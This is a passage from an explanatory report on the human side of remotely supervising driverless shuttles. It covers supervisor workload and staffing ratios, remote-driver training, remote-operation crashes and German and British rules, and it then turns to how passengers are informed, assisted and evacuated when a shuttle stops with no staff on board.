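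Participants handled three types of request. When the vehicle had stopped because of reflections in a puddle, they gave it clearance to continue. When a parked vehicle blocked the lane, they set points for a path around it. When the road was closed, they chose another route.

Participants first did each task by itself. They then repeated the tasks while listening to a digit every five seconds. In the easier version, they said whether each digit matched the previous one, and in the harder version, whether it matched the digit two before it. The table shows simple averages across the three tasks.

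| Measure | No memory task | Easier memory task | Harder memory task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to accept a request | 7.0 seconds | 6.2 seconds | 6.1 seconds |
| Time to complete it | 43 seconds | 41 seconds | 47 seconds |
| Perceived situation awareness (SART, −5 to 13) | 7.6 | 7.1 | 6.0 |
| Perceived workload (NASA-TLX, 1 to 21) | 6.5 | 8.7 | 10.3 |

The harder memory task significantly lowered perceived awareness and raised workload. Participants took longer to complete requests than with the easier version, but not significantly longer than with no memory task. Practice may have hidden some of the effect, because everyone began without the memory task. The digits were spoken, so they interfered little with the visual work, and a second vehicle's video would probably be more disruptive.

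The study shows that people can learn this workplace quickly and handle routine requests in under a minute. It provides less evidence about safety, because the supposed obstacle in the first task was always a harmless reflection in a puddle, and participants never had to refuse clearance because of a real obstacle. A company could add trials with a solid object in the puddle and count how often supervisors send the vehicle towards it.

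Schrank and colleagues recommend that supervisors provide only remote assistance at first, and that someone else handle work such as talking to passengers. They cautiously suggest that one person could assist several vehicles, as long as that person does not have to deal with more than one at a time.

### A control room in service

The control room that Fox and Martelaro observed in the United States was less orderly. Staff monitored several shuttles using a combination of programs, often with more than ten windows open. Urgent alerts appeared in only one tab of one program and made no sound, so a supervisor reading fault data in another window could miss an alert even while looking at the screen.

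Participants in the German study accepted requests within about seven seconds, but a company cannot assume its supervisors will respond as quickly in a room like this. It could measure their response time by triggering an urgent alert while a supervisor is working in another window. If the supervisor takes a minute to notice the alert, adding a sound would probably help more than another reminder to check the tab.

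Fault data were not always available remotely, so staff sent each other photographs through messaging apps. Because the emergency button connected passengers to the overseas support centre, the person who answered could have different information about an incident from the people monitoring the shuttle.

Fox and Martelaro recommend audible alerts for urgent problems, larger or additional monitors, and clear rules about which supervisor monitors which shuttle. Extra screen space alone could just spread the same ten windows over a wider area. It would make more sense to put all requests in one list first, as the German workplace did, and then decide how many screens are needed. Each alert should name the person responsible, since two supervisors who both see it may each expect the other to answer.

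### How many vehicles per supervisor?

A company can begin by calculating utilisation, the share of a supervisor's time that requests take up:

utilisation = vehicles × requests per vehicle per hour × minutes per request ÷ 60

The minutes per request should include everything the supervisor does before being free to help another vehicle. In the German study, participants took about 58 seconds to accept and complete a blocked-lane request when they had no memory task. A supervisor in service might spend another minute watching the shuttle drive round the obstacle and one more recording what happened, for a total of about three minutes. If ten shuttles each make one such request an hour, utilisation is 10 × 1 × 3 ÷ 60, or 50%.

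Requests can arrive close together, so a shuttle may have to wait even though this seems to leave one person enough spare time to supervise 20 shuttles. The table shows the average wait before the supervisor starts on a request, assuming that requests come at random times, that handling times vary randomly around an average of three minutes, and that a stopped shuttle makes no further requests.

| Shuttles | Calculated utilisation | Average wait |
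|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25% | 0.7 minutes |
| 10 | 50% | 1.9 minutes |
| 15 | 75% | 4.2 minutes |
| 20 | 100% | 8.3 minutes |

With 20 shuttles, passengers would wait more than eight minutes on average before anyone began to help, and some would wait much longer. A company should therefore base the number of vehicles on how long a stopped shuttle can safely wait.

Waits are even longer than this when one failure stops several vehicles. During the Dutch rail tests, the train repeatedly lost its connection in the same place because visitors' phones were using the same network at a festival near Enschede station, which drew 17,500 people.

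Suppose a similar outage stops all ten shuttles, and all ten send help requests when the network returns. If each request takes three minutes to handle, the last shuttle waits 27 minutes and the average wait is 13.5 minutes. If this happens once in every 100 hours of service, it adds only 30 minutes of work and raises utilisation from 50% to 50.5%. A manager looking at average utilisation would hardly notice the problem.

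Four supervisors could deal with all ten shuttles in nine minutes, because none would have to handle more than three. They might normally do other work in the same building. The request list should place a shuttle standing on tram tracks above one parked at a stop, even if the parked shuttle's request arrived first.

Extra supervisors cannot help while the network is down. To handle an outage, a company needs a second network that is unlikely to fail at the same time, staff who can reach the vehicles, or shuttles that can safely restart by themselves. It can also check the local calendar for festivals and add staff or suspend a route during them.

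The number of requests varies so much that one company's ratio of supervisors to vehicles is a poor guide for another. Schrank and colleagues cite a 2023 report that the robotaxi company Cruise had one remote assistant for about 15 to 20 vehicles. If each request took one minute, a supervisor with 20 vehicles would reach 50% utilisation at 1.5 requests per vehicle per hour. On the RealLabHH service in Hamburg, on-board operators intervened 30 times an hour. If each intervention took a remote supervisor about 40 seconds, as accepting and completing a simple clearance did in the German simulation, one such shuttle would occupy the supervisor for about a third of every hour, and two for about two-thirds.

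A company could set its own number as follows:

1. Use logs from services with a safety operator on board to estimate how often each shuttle will need help.
2. Time complete requests in a simulation, including watching the shuttle and writing the record.
3. Set a maximum wait for a stopped shuttle, based on the most dangerous place on the route where it could stop.
4. Choose the largest number of shuttles that keeps nearly all waits below this limit.
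5. Rehearse a failure that stops every shuttle, and add supervisors or reduce the fleet if the last one waits too long.

The formula is less useful for remote driving, because the driver cannot turn away from one vehicle to answer another request. If one shuttle needs ten minutes of remote driving, somebody else has to supervise the rest of the fleet.

### Training remote drivers

The Dutch train drivers, all qualified, received a written briefing two working days before their training, then half an hour of instruction at the desk. They then made three practice runs of about ten minutes each, with less help from the trainer each time. All quickly learned to accelerate and brake remotely.

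Drivers still had difficulty judging distance and often thought they were closer to the buffer at the end of the track than they were. They improved when someone told them the train's actual position, but this feedback would not normally be available without staff on board. Braakman and colleagues suggest distance-measuring tools or side-view cameras as solutions.

Drivers also misjudged braking, particularly when stopping from high speed. One reason was that the lightest setting on the remote lever braked harder than the same setting in the train. Trainers can warn drivers about this difference, but it is better to make the two levers respond the same way, so that someone who alternates between the cab and the control room doesn't have to relearn the brakes each time.

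The most serious error came after a driver had completed several runs and received a compliment from the test leader. The driver did not consciously register a yellow signal, then mistook the red signal after it for yellow. The safety driver stopped the train before the red signal. The driver later admitted to having been overconfident and trying to drive more normally and less cautiously. Braakman and colleagues also point to tiredness, expectations from earlier trips and the difficulty of telling red from yellow on the screen, although further practice would not correct the colours in the camera image.

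Trainers noticed fatigue after about four hours of remote driving, including breaks, although a normal driving shift lasts eight to ten hours. Two drivers had symptoms that suggested mild motion sickness. It is unclear whether fatigue would lessen with experience, because each participant drove remotely for only one day.

In a longer American study of private cars, *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving*, Hans and Adamy (2025) analysed 14,292 kilometres of training drives by 25 remote drivers in Las Vegas. Safety drivers in the cars intervened 183 times because of the remote drivers' mistakes, or about 1.3 times per 100 kilometres. Hans works for Vay, which runs the remote driving service.

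Interventions became much less frequent over the first 400 to 500 kilometres, after which progress slowed. Driving 500 kilometres at the study's average speed takes about 23 hours, whereas the Dutch train drivers had roughly half an hour of practice. Of 19 remote drivers who completed a questionnaire, 11 named braking as a challenge, more than any other manoeuvre. They mentioned the lack of physical feedback and the difficulty of judging speed and distance.

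The learning curve may overstate how much a typical driver improves, because weaker drivers may have left the programme early. If all 25 drivers had reached 800 kilometres, they would have covered 7,500 kilometres between their 500th and 800th, but the data include only 4,665, so some had evidently not driven that far. The drives also took place in daylight and without rain, on streets with speed limits of up to 35 mph.

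As a cautious first estimate, shuttle drivers need 20 to 25 hours of remote driving practice with someone on board. The trainer should measure every stop and tell the driver the result, but withhold this feedback during the final test. Drivers should also practise losing the connection, at low speed on a closed course. Completing the hours should not be enough to let a driver work alone, since the Las Vegas drivers differed greatly at first.

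### Collisions under remote operation

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated vehicles and publishes the records. Tesla at first withheld the descriptions of its robotaxi crashes as confidential. Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes* reports that the company later released them for all 17 crashes, most of which were not the automation's fault.

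Two Tesla robotaxis crashed in Austin, Texas, while being driven remotely. According to Particle.news' *Unredacted NHTSA Reports Show Tesla Robotaxi Crashes Under Remote Control*, a remote driver drove one car up a kerb and into a metal fence in July 2025, and the safety monitor in the car reported minor injuries. The other car hit a temporary construction barricade in January 2026. Both cars were travelling at about 8 or 9 mph and had no passengers.

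A third crash happened in Houston in May 2026 (Tesla report 13781-15395). According to Tesla's account, quoted by Electrek (2026), a Model Y needed help to leave a dead-end road and went onto a grassy slope. As the "remote assistance operator" continued to recover it, the car hit a hidden tree stump at 2 mph. The damage was minor and nobody was hurt.

Delay is unlikely to explain the Houston crash, because a car travelling at 2 mph moves less than 20 centimetres in 200 milliseconds. The supervisor probably could not see the stump, and a driver in the car might have missed it too. Someone at the scene could have got out and walked over the grass first, which may be safer whenever a vehicle has to leave the road.

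Tesla's wording leaves it unclear whether this was assistance or driving. The report refers to remote assistance, but Tesla entered the operator type as "Remote (Commercial / Test)", a category for people outside the vehicle who are capable of remote driving. Under the test that Shi and colleagues propose, it was assistance if the supervisor suggested a path and driving if the supervisor controlled the steering and motor directly. The car's data should show which of these happened. Either way, the supervisor needed to watch continuously, because the automation may not have been able to avoid obstacles on a grassy slope.

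The records do not give the distance or time that Tesla's staff spent driving remotely, so they cannot show how dangerous it is. Three low-speed crashes would be alarming in 50 hours of remote driving, but perhaps not in 50,000. The crash count may also have risen. By 24 November, the critical blog post *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026) counted five interventions by remote operators in the latest records, though an intervention does not necessarily cause a crash.

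NHTSA's official data sorts crashes by the type of automation that the company reported as engaged, and the agency warns that companies sometimes gave the wrong type in earlier reports. A crash under remote control could therefore be listed as a crash under automation, or vice versa, so it is worth reading the individual crash descriptions as well as the categories.

### What the rules require

German law has required a "technical supervisor" for Level 4 vehicles since 2021. In Shi and colleagues' terms, this role is remote assistance, because the vehicle must always do the driving. When the vehicle cannot continue, it has to perform a minimal risk manoeuvre and send the supervisor the necessary information. The supervisor can approve a manoeuvre or suggest another, but the vehicle must check the manoeuvre and refuse it if it would put someone at risk.

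The supervisor must also be able to deactivate the automation, assess signals about the vehicle's condition, take measures to secure it and contact the passengers after a minimal risk manoeuvre. The law does not generally require the supervisor to monitor the vehicle continuously, and the supervisor's intervention must not be time-critical. A company therefore cannot rely on the supervisor, as it might on a safety operator on board, to notice a pedestrian the shuttle has failed to detect.

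Supervisors need a degree or a state-certified technician's qualification in a field such as mechanical or electrical engineering. This training should help them understand faults, but it is weak evidence that they can judge traffic from a video, so companies need to test that skill separately.

Germany has also allowed remote driving on public roads since December 2025, under a separate ordinance limited to five years. A company that wants its supervisors to approve manoeuvres and also drive remotely would have to meet both sets of rules.

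In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets the government license companies to oversee journeys with no responsible driver on board. A licensed company has general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems, and regulations set the detailed requirements. BSI Flex 1887, a 2024 guide from the British Standards Institution, covers the human factors of remote operation in tests and early trials. The guide is not law, so a service that follows it must still get any permission it needs.

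The German rules also affect staffing, because after a minimal risk manoeuvre the technical supervisor has to investigate what triggered it and whether it was necessary, and document the findings, before releasing the vehicle. If a network outage stops ten shuttles, the supervisor cannot release them all at once, even if the cause seems obvious, because one may have stopped for a blocked sensor a few seconds before the network failed.

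## Preparing passengers for failures without a driver

When a remote supervisor has to deal with several stopped shuttles in turn, passengers in the last one may wait almost half an hour without staff on board. They need enough situation awareness to decide what to do, but they do not need to follow the traffic as a safety operator does. When a shuttle stops unexpectedly, passengers need answers to five questions.

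| Passenger's question | How a driver or safety operator answers it | What can replace this |
|---|---|---|
| What happened? | Looks at the street and the fault message, then explains | An automatic message giving the cause, if the shuttle has identified it |
| Am I safe? | Checks for injuries, smoke and approaching traffic | A supervisor who checks the cameras and speaks to the passengers |
| What should I do? | Asks people to stay seated, or leads them out | A recorded instruction, which the supervisor confirms or changes |
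| Who is helping? | Is visibly there, and calls the control room | A message that changes when a person answers |
| How long will it take? | Estimates from experience | A time estimate, with corrections |

A safety operator also notices which passengers have not understood and explains again. A recorded announcement plays the same way even when a passenger is wearing headphones and may not hear it.

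### What a display can explain

Shi and colleagues leave open whether and how passengers should learn that someone is operating their vehicle remotely. They cite a study that tested part of this question, *Transparent internal human-machine interfaces in highly automated shuttles* (Brandt, Wilbrink and Oehl, 2024). In this online experiment, 49 people were asked to imagine riding through Berlin in a shuttle that performs a minimal risk manoeuvre because a car is blocking the road. The shuttle's display had five versions, each with one more piece of information than the last, and every participant saw all five in random order.

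After each version, participants rated how well they understood the shuttle and could predict what it would do, using a questionnaire normally scored from 1 to 5. They also rated how usable the display was.

| Information about the stop | Understanding and predictability | Usability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.78 | 4.29 |
| Symbol and the words "Obstacle detected" | 3.39 | 4.91 |
| Also: request sent to technical assistance | 3.56 | 4.79 |
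| Also: expected delay | 3.86 | 5.16 |
| Also: a bar showing the next steps | 4.13 | 5.06 |

Understanding rose by 1.35 points in total, and almost half of that came from adding the two words and symbol that gave the cause. No other single addition had a statistically significant effect on understanding, although larger differences, such as the one between the request version and the full version, were also significant. For usability, the only significant difference was between no information and the version with the expected delay. A company with room for two facts on a small screen should therefore probably show the cause and the delay.

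The experiment did not measure trust directly. Brandt and colleagues point out that shuttle passengers, who never have to drive, may base their trust on experience rather than understanding. The ratings also show how well people felt they understood the stop, not whether they were right. Participants looked at still pictures with no time limit, and anyone who saw all five versions could have guessed the experiment's purpose.

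None of the display versions showed passengers whether they were safe or what they should do. A passenger could rate the most detailed display highly and still step out into traffic. A follow-up study could ask participants what they would do next and count the dangerous answers.

The wording also has to remain true when something else fails. If the shuttle has lost its connection, a message saying it has requested help is false. "Trying to contact the control room" is accurate until somebody answers. Passengers need to know that a person has answered, but probably not whether that person then gives remote assistance or drives remotely.

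### Stay inside or leave?

In *Safety and security perception in shared autonomous shuttles*, Bolzmacher, Panëels and colleagues tested instructions as well as explanations. In an online survey, 66 people, mostly French, watched mock-ups of a shuttle's screens and announcements. Only nine had ridden in an automated shuttle before.

Most participants found the instruction to stay inside clear (57) and reassuring (52). The instruction to leave reassured 21 participants and did not reassure 22, while 23 were neutral. Some said that the flashing red border increased their stress. Reassurance may be the wrong aim for the instruction to leave, because passengers should not feel comfortable staying in a smoke-filled shuttle. It is more important that they leave promptly by the safe door and stay out of the road.

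When the shuttle told them to stay inside, 58 wanted to know the cause and 56 the expected delay. Fifty wanted a way to contact the remote operator, and 46 wanted to see where help was. Forty-four preferred updates only when something changed rather than at fixed intervals.

The researchers then put 12 people through a similar sequence on a Spanish test track. They rode three at a time in a small shuttle that an operator on board drove by joystick at up to 15 km/h. The ride included an evasive manoeuvre, an emergency stop and a simulated breakdown, after which the screen displayed an instruction to get out. Eight of the 12 found the emergency-stop instructions clear. All 12 worked for Tecnalia, one of the organisations running the study, and had technical training in automated transport, so the public may well find the instructions less clear than they did.

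A display can also reveal too much about passengers. The map that Brandt and colleagues used showed where the other passengers would get off. Only 23 of the 66 people in the French survey wanted a shuttle to show this, even anonymously. Women were significantly less likely than men to feel safer when others knew where they got on and off. Removing this information protects privacy and leaves more room for the emergency message.

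### Calling for help

Passengers must also be able to tell the control room about something it has not noticed. Mayas, Sheibani and Hirth (2024), in *Expectations of Emergency Communication Systems in Autonomous Bus Shuttles*, asked 114 people how likely they would be to use different ways of getting help. The table shows some of their ratings for equipment built into the shuttle, from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely).

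| Way of getting help | Fire | Unconscious passenger | Armed robbery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice call | 4.18 | 4.09 | 2.96 |
| SOS button | 4.18 | 3.70 | 4.28 |
| Video call | 3.46 | 3.54 | 2.51 |
| Step-by-step guide | 3.18 | 2.96 | 1.89 |
| Chatbot | 2.11 | 2.20 | 1.86 |
| Doing nothing | 1.56 | 1.46 | 1.96 |

A shuttle therefore needs both a voice link and a silent alarm button, because a passenger facing a robber may not dare to speak. Both need to connect to someone who can see the shuttle. One American service's emergency calls went to an overseas support centre that could not. The low ratings for a chatbot suggest that passengers should not have to go through one to reach a person.

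The respondents came from university mailing lists and had an average age of 31, so the survey provides little evidence about older passengers. The low ratings for doing nothing may also be optimistic, because in a real emergency each passenger may wait for another to act. Mayas and colleagues cite research recommending clear audio and text instructions to counter this. A supervisor can also address one person directly: "You in the green jacket by the door, please check whether he is breathing."

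### How passengers adapt

Passengers who know a shuttle well may behave less carefully than its designers expect. After fifty smooth trips, a standing passenger may stop holding on. The German Aerospace Center (DLR, 2025) mentions leaves on the road as an everyday cause of minimal risk manoeuvres, which bring the shuttle to a stop. A commuter who has sat through ten of these stops may not look up at the eleventh, when the screen shows an instruction to get out. That instruction should therefore come with a sound that passengers never hear during routine stops.

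No study appears to have followed shuttle passengers for months and recorded whether they still held on, wore belts or listened to messages. The closest evidence on what passengers do, rather than what they say, comes from a test on a Berlin office campus. For *Passenger opinions of the perceived safety and interaction with automated shuttles* (2020), Nordhoff, Stapel and colleagues took 119 people on 62 rides in a shuttle with a top speed of 13 km/h. A safety steward was on board, but the researchers introduced the steward as a note-taker so that riders would feel more independent.

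On 28 of the 62 rides, passengers pressed the emergency button to see what the shuttle would do. The researchers had told them they could, so the rate in ordinary service should be much lower. The passengers were also acting out of curiosity about a new vehicle rather than habit. But even one press can throw a standing passenger off balance or surprise a driver behind. A separate button for contacting a control room was not working during the tests. Passengers should be able to use a button like that to check whether anyone is there without stopping the shuttle.

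Of the 66 people Bolzmacher and colleagues surveyed, 64 wanted a seat belt reminder that appears only when someone has not fastened their belt. This preference makes sense because people soon stop noticing a message that plays on every trip. Forty-six wanted the remote operator to step in if a passenger ignored the reminder. A shuttle could also stay put until everyone is belted, but one passenger who refused would then delay the rest. Nobody appears to have tested which approach gets more people to wear a belt.

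Remote staff sometimes intervene because of how passengers behave. Neuman (2026), in *Waymo called the cops on teen riders, raising privacy concerns*, reports that Waymo disabled a robotaxi and alerted the police because two 15-year-olds were allegedly drinking alcohol and shooting toy guns from it. A shuttle company needs to tell passengers when staff can watch and listen. If it stops a shuttle because of one passenger, it should also make sure the other passengers can get out.

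### Asleep or ill?

Sleeping passengers are harder to deal with because, from a distance, they can look as if they have collapsed. Carlson and Lung (2026) report in *Robotaxi Riders Are Falling Asleep, Sparking Frantic 911 Calls* that emergency services in Austin, Texas, recorded 99 calls about "sleepers" in Waymo's first nine months there. Remote staff look at the interior cameras and try to wake the passenger through the speakers. If the passenger doesn't respond, company rules often require staff to call 911.

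In Los Angeles, a man fell asleep on a six-minute trip home. A remote assistant repeatedly tried to wake him, then called 911. Firefighters opened the door nearly an hour after the trip ended. The man was fine, but that delay would have been fatal for someone in cardiac arrest.

If the remote operator cannot tell whether a passenger is breathing, dispatchers may have to treat the call as a heart attack. Ambulance crews in Austin therefore went out dozens of times for people who mostly just needed waking. However, about three of the 99 calls ended with the passenger going to hospital, according to PCWPlus' *Elalszanak az utasok a robotaxikban, sorra riasztják miattuk a mentőket*.

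Better cameras or a breathing sensor would reduce false alarms, but they would not justify ignoring an unresponsive passenger. Suppose a sensor correctly flags 90% of ill passengers and wrongly flags 20% of sleeping ones. Out of 100 unresponsive passengers, three of them ill, it would flag about 22. If crews went only to the flagged passengers, they would avoid 78 trips but miss an ill passenger about once every 330 calls. At Austin's rate of 132 calls a year, that is about one person every two and a half years. It is safer to use the sensor to decide how urgently to send someone and whether to send an ambulance or a nearby attendant.

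The best evidence that a passenger is only asleep is that they wake up and answer sensibly. A supervisor could work through the following steps, after agreeing the time limits with the local ambulance service:

1. A minute before the stop, the shuttle brightens the lights and announces it.
2. If a passenger does not move on arrival, the supervisor speaks to them directly at a higher volume and asks them to raise a hand.
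3. The supervisor asks another passenger, if there is one, to touch the person's shoulder.
4. Meanwhile, a colleague checks the recording. Someone who nodded off gradually is more likely to be asleep than someone who suddenly slumped.
5. If there is no response after two minutes, the supervisor calls an ambulance. If the person has fallen, is injured or does not seem to be breathing normally, the supervisor calls at once.

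A passenger who wakes but is confused or cannot speak clearly may be drunk or having a stroke, so the supervisor should still call for medical help. Unlike a robotaxi, a shuttle on a loop may have no record of where a passenger meant to get off, so a sick person could ride around for hours. The supervisor should therefore check the cabin at the end of each lap.

### Falls and evacuation

Hard braking endangers standing passengers, but there appears to be no published count of falls in automated shuttles. Nordhoff and colleagues asked riders to mark any pain or abrupt movement on a diagram of the body, but put the answers in an annex. With 119 riders, their study was too small to establish how common falls are. Even if no one had fallen, the true rate could have been as high as one in 40 riders.

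A simple calculation shows why falls are likely. Suppose a passenger stands facing forwards without holding on, with their centre of gravity 1 metre above the floor. They can resist steady braking by leaning back until their weight is over their heels. If their heels are 10 centimetres behind their normal balance point, they can withstand braking of up to 9.8 × 0.1, or about 1 metre per second squared. Beyond that, they have to step or grab something. The bus in the Gothenburg collision braked at about 2.6 metres per second squared, more than twice that limit.

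A shuttle travelling at 13 km/h needs 2.6 metres to stop if it brakes at 2.5 metres per second squared, and 6.5 metres if it brakes at 1 metre per second squared. If it has the extra four metres, braking gently may prevent a passenger from falling without endangering anyone outside. Otherwise, only seats, belts and handholds can help, because passengers cannot hear and obey a warning in the second before the shuttle brakes. A company that removes its safety operators could require everyone to sit, and use the cabin cameras to count how many people stand anyway.

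There is even less evidence on evacuation. The ride in Spain came closest to testing it, but the passengers were healthy employees with an operator beside them. No published study appears to have observed ordinary passengers evacuating a shuttle with no staff on board.

A company can run its own drill in an afternoon. Staff park a shuttle at the depot, fill it with people who have never used it, switch off the main power and play a recorded instruction to leave. They record how long the last person takes to get out, and who tries the wrong door, goes back for a bag or steps into the marked traffic lane. The group should include people with disabilities, with helpers close by, because an average time for people who can all walk, see and hear would not reveal the most serious problems.

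### Why acceptance does not predict behaviour

Surveys are much more common than drills. For the *ATO Human Factors Impact Assessment Analysis Report*, Lo, Kusumastuti and colleagues asked 519 people in 23 European countries about automated trains. They recruited most of them through a commercial panel, which paid each person €1.50, and the rest through social media. The sample was 61% male with an average age of 37, and almost half came from southern Europe, so it does not represent Europe as a whole.

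Participants read a description of each Grade of Automation and chose the one they found most acceptable. GoA3, with an attendant but no driver, was the most popular at 47%. GoA2, with a driver in the cab, followed at 36%, then manual driving at 10%. Only 7% chose GoA4, with no staff on board.

Lo and colleagues interpret this as substantial resistance to unstaffed trains. The question may exaggerate that resistance, because someone who prefers an attendant might still board a train without one. When asked about human or autonomous operation in general, 53% of respondents had no preference, 35% preferred a human and 12% preferred automation. Still, the concern about missing staff is consistent with earlier studies that Lo and colleagues reviewed, in which people feared dealing with an assault or illness alone and did not trust remote staff to help.

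A company cannot predict from these answers how passengers would behave in a stopped train or shuttle. Hentati and Moldovan (2026), in *Integrating Human-Centred Design Approach Into the Safety Assurance of CCAM Systems*, distinguish acceptability, which people judge before using a system, from acceptance, which develops after they have used it. Most people in the rail survey had never tried the service they were judging. Even passengers who had taken many normal trips would be judging the service without having experienced a failure.

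Behaviour in an emergency depends on things a survey does not measure, such as whether the passenger hears the message, what the other passengers are doing and whether the door opens. A nervous passenger who would have preferred an attendant may be better prepared than an enthusiast, having read the safety notice and learned where the door release is. The survey is useful for predicting who might avoid an unstaffed service, and it suggests that visible help would attract more passengers. To find out whether passengers would follow an instruction, a company has to run trials in which they are given one and observe their response.

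### A stalled shuttle, minute by minute

Suppose a shuttle with six passengers stops in a side street because of a steering fault and cannot continue. One passenger is deaf, one is blind and one uses a wheelchair. There is no smoke, and the street is quiet. The times are illustrative and assume that an attendant can reach any part of the route within 15 minutes.

| Time | Shuttle and control room | What passengers hear and read |
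|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | The shuttle switches on its hazard lights, keeps the doors closed and sends a request | A tone sounds and the cabin lights flash twice |
| 0:05 | The shuttle plays a message stored on board, so it works without a network | "We have stopped because of a fault. Please stay seated. We are contacting the control room." |
| 0:30 | The supervisor answers and checks the cabin and street cameras | "This is the control room. I can see you. Is anyone hurt?" The screen shows the same words, with buttons for yes and no |
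| 1:00 | The supervisor speaks to anyone who has not responded, and asks a neighbour to help | A direct question to one person at a time |
| 2:00 | The supervisor decides that staying inside is safer, and sends an attendant and a replacement vehicle with a ramp | "You are safe inside. A colleague will be here in about 15 minutes." |
| 5:00 | The supervisor asks whether anyone needs medicine, is too hot or cold, or has an urgent connection | The screen counts down the wait, and the speakers announce any change |
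| 10:00 | The supervisor checks the cabin again and calls the attendant | "Your helper is now about seven minutes away." |
| 17:00 | The attendant arrives, checks the traffic and opens the door | The attendant explains what will happen next |
| 25:00 | Everyone has changed vehicles, and the attendant counts six people | The supervisor stays on the line until the replacement vehicle leaves |

If nobody in the control room has answered after a minute, the message should change to tell passengers that no one has answered yet, repeat that they should stay inside unless they see smoke or fire, and give a telephone number that reaches a different team. The most likely reason for the delay is a queue, since the supervisor may be dealing with nine other shuttles. A colleague with no other duties could at least speak to the passengers.

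A deaf passenger cannot use a voice call, so everything spoken, including what the supervisor says live, needs to appear on the screen as text. The passenger also needs to be able to answer, and can use the yes and no buttons for urgent questions and a text link for the rest. One participant on the Spanish test track found the screen hard to read from a steep angle, so the shuttle may need more than one screen.

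Blind passengers can hear the announcements but cannot see the countdown, the buttons or the street. The emergency button should have a shape they can find by touch, and they should be able to hear the remaining time by asking for it aloud. "Leave by the door" is a poor instruction for someone who does not know which side faces the traffic. The supervisor should say where the door is, how high the step is and what is outside, and then ask whether another passenger is willing to offer an arm.

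Information alone cannot get the wheelchair user out if the ramp has no power. Waiting inside for the attendant is reasonable during an ordinary fault, but not if smoke appears at the fourth minute. The supervisor would then release the doors, tell everyone to leave and wait on the pavement, and call the fire service. The supervisor should say in the first sentence of that call that a wheelchair user is still on board.

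The fire service may take ten minutes to arrive, so an untrained passenger must be able to lower the ramp by hand using only a picture and two lines of text. The company can test this at the depot, with the power off and people who have no training. If they cannot get a passenger in a wheelchair out before a battery fire would make the cabin unsafe, the shuttle still needs a member of staff on board.
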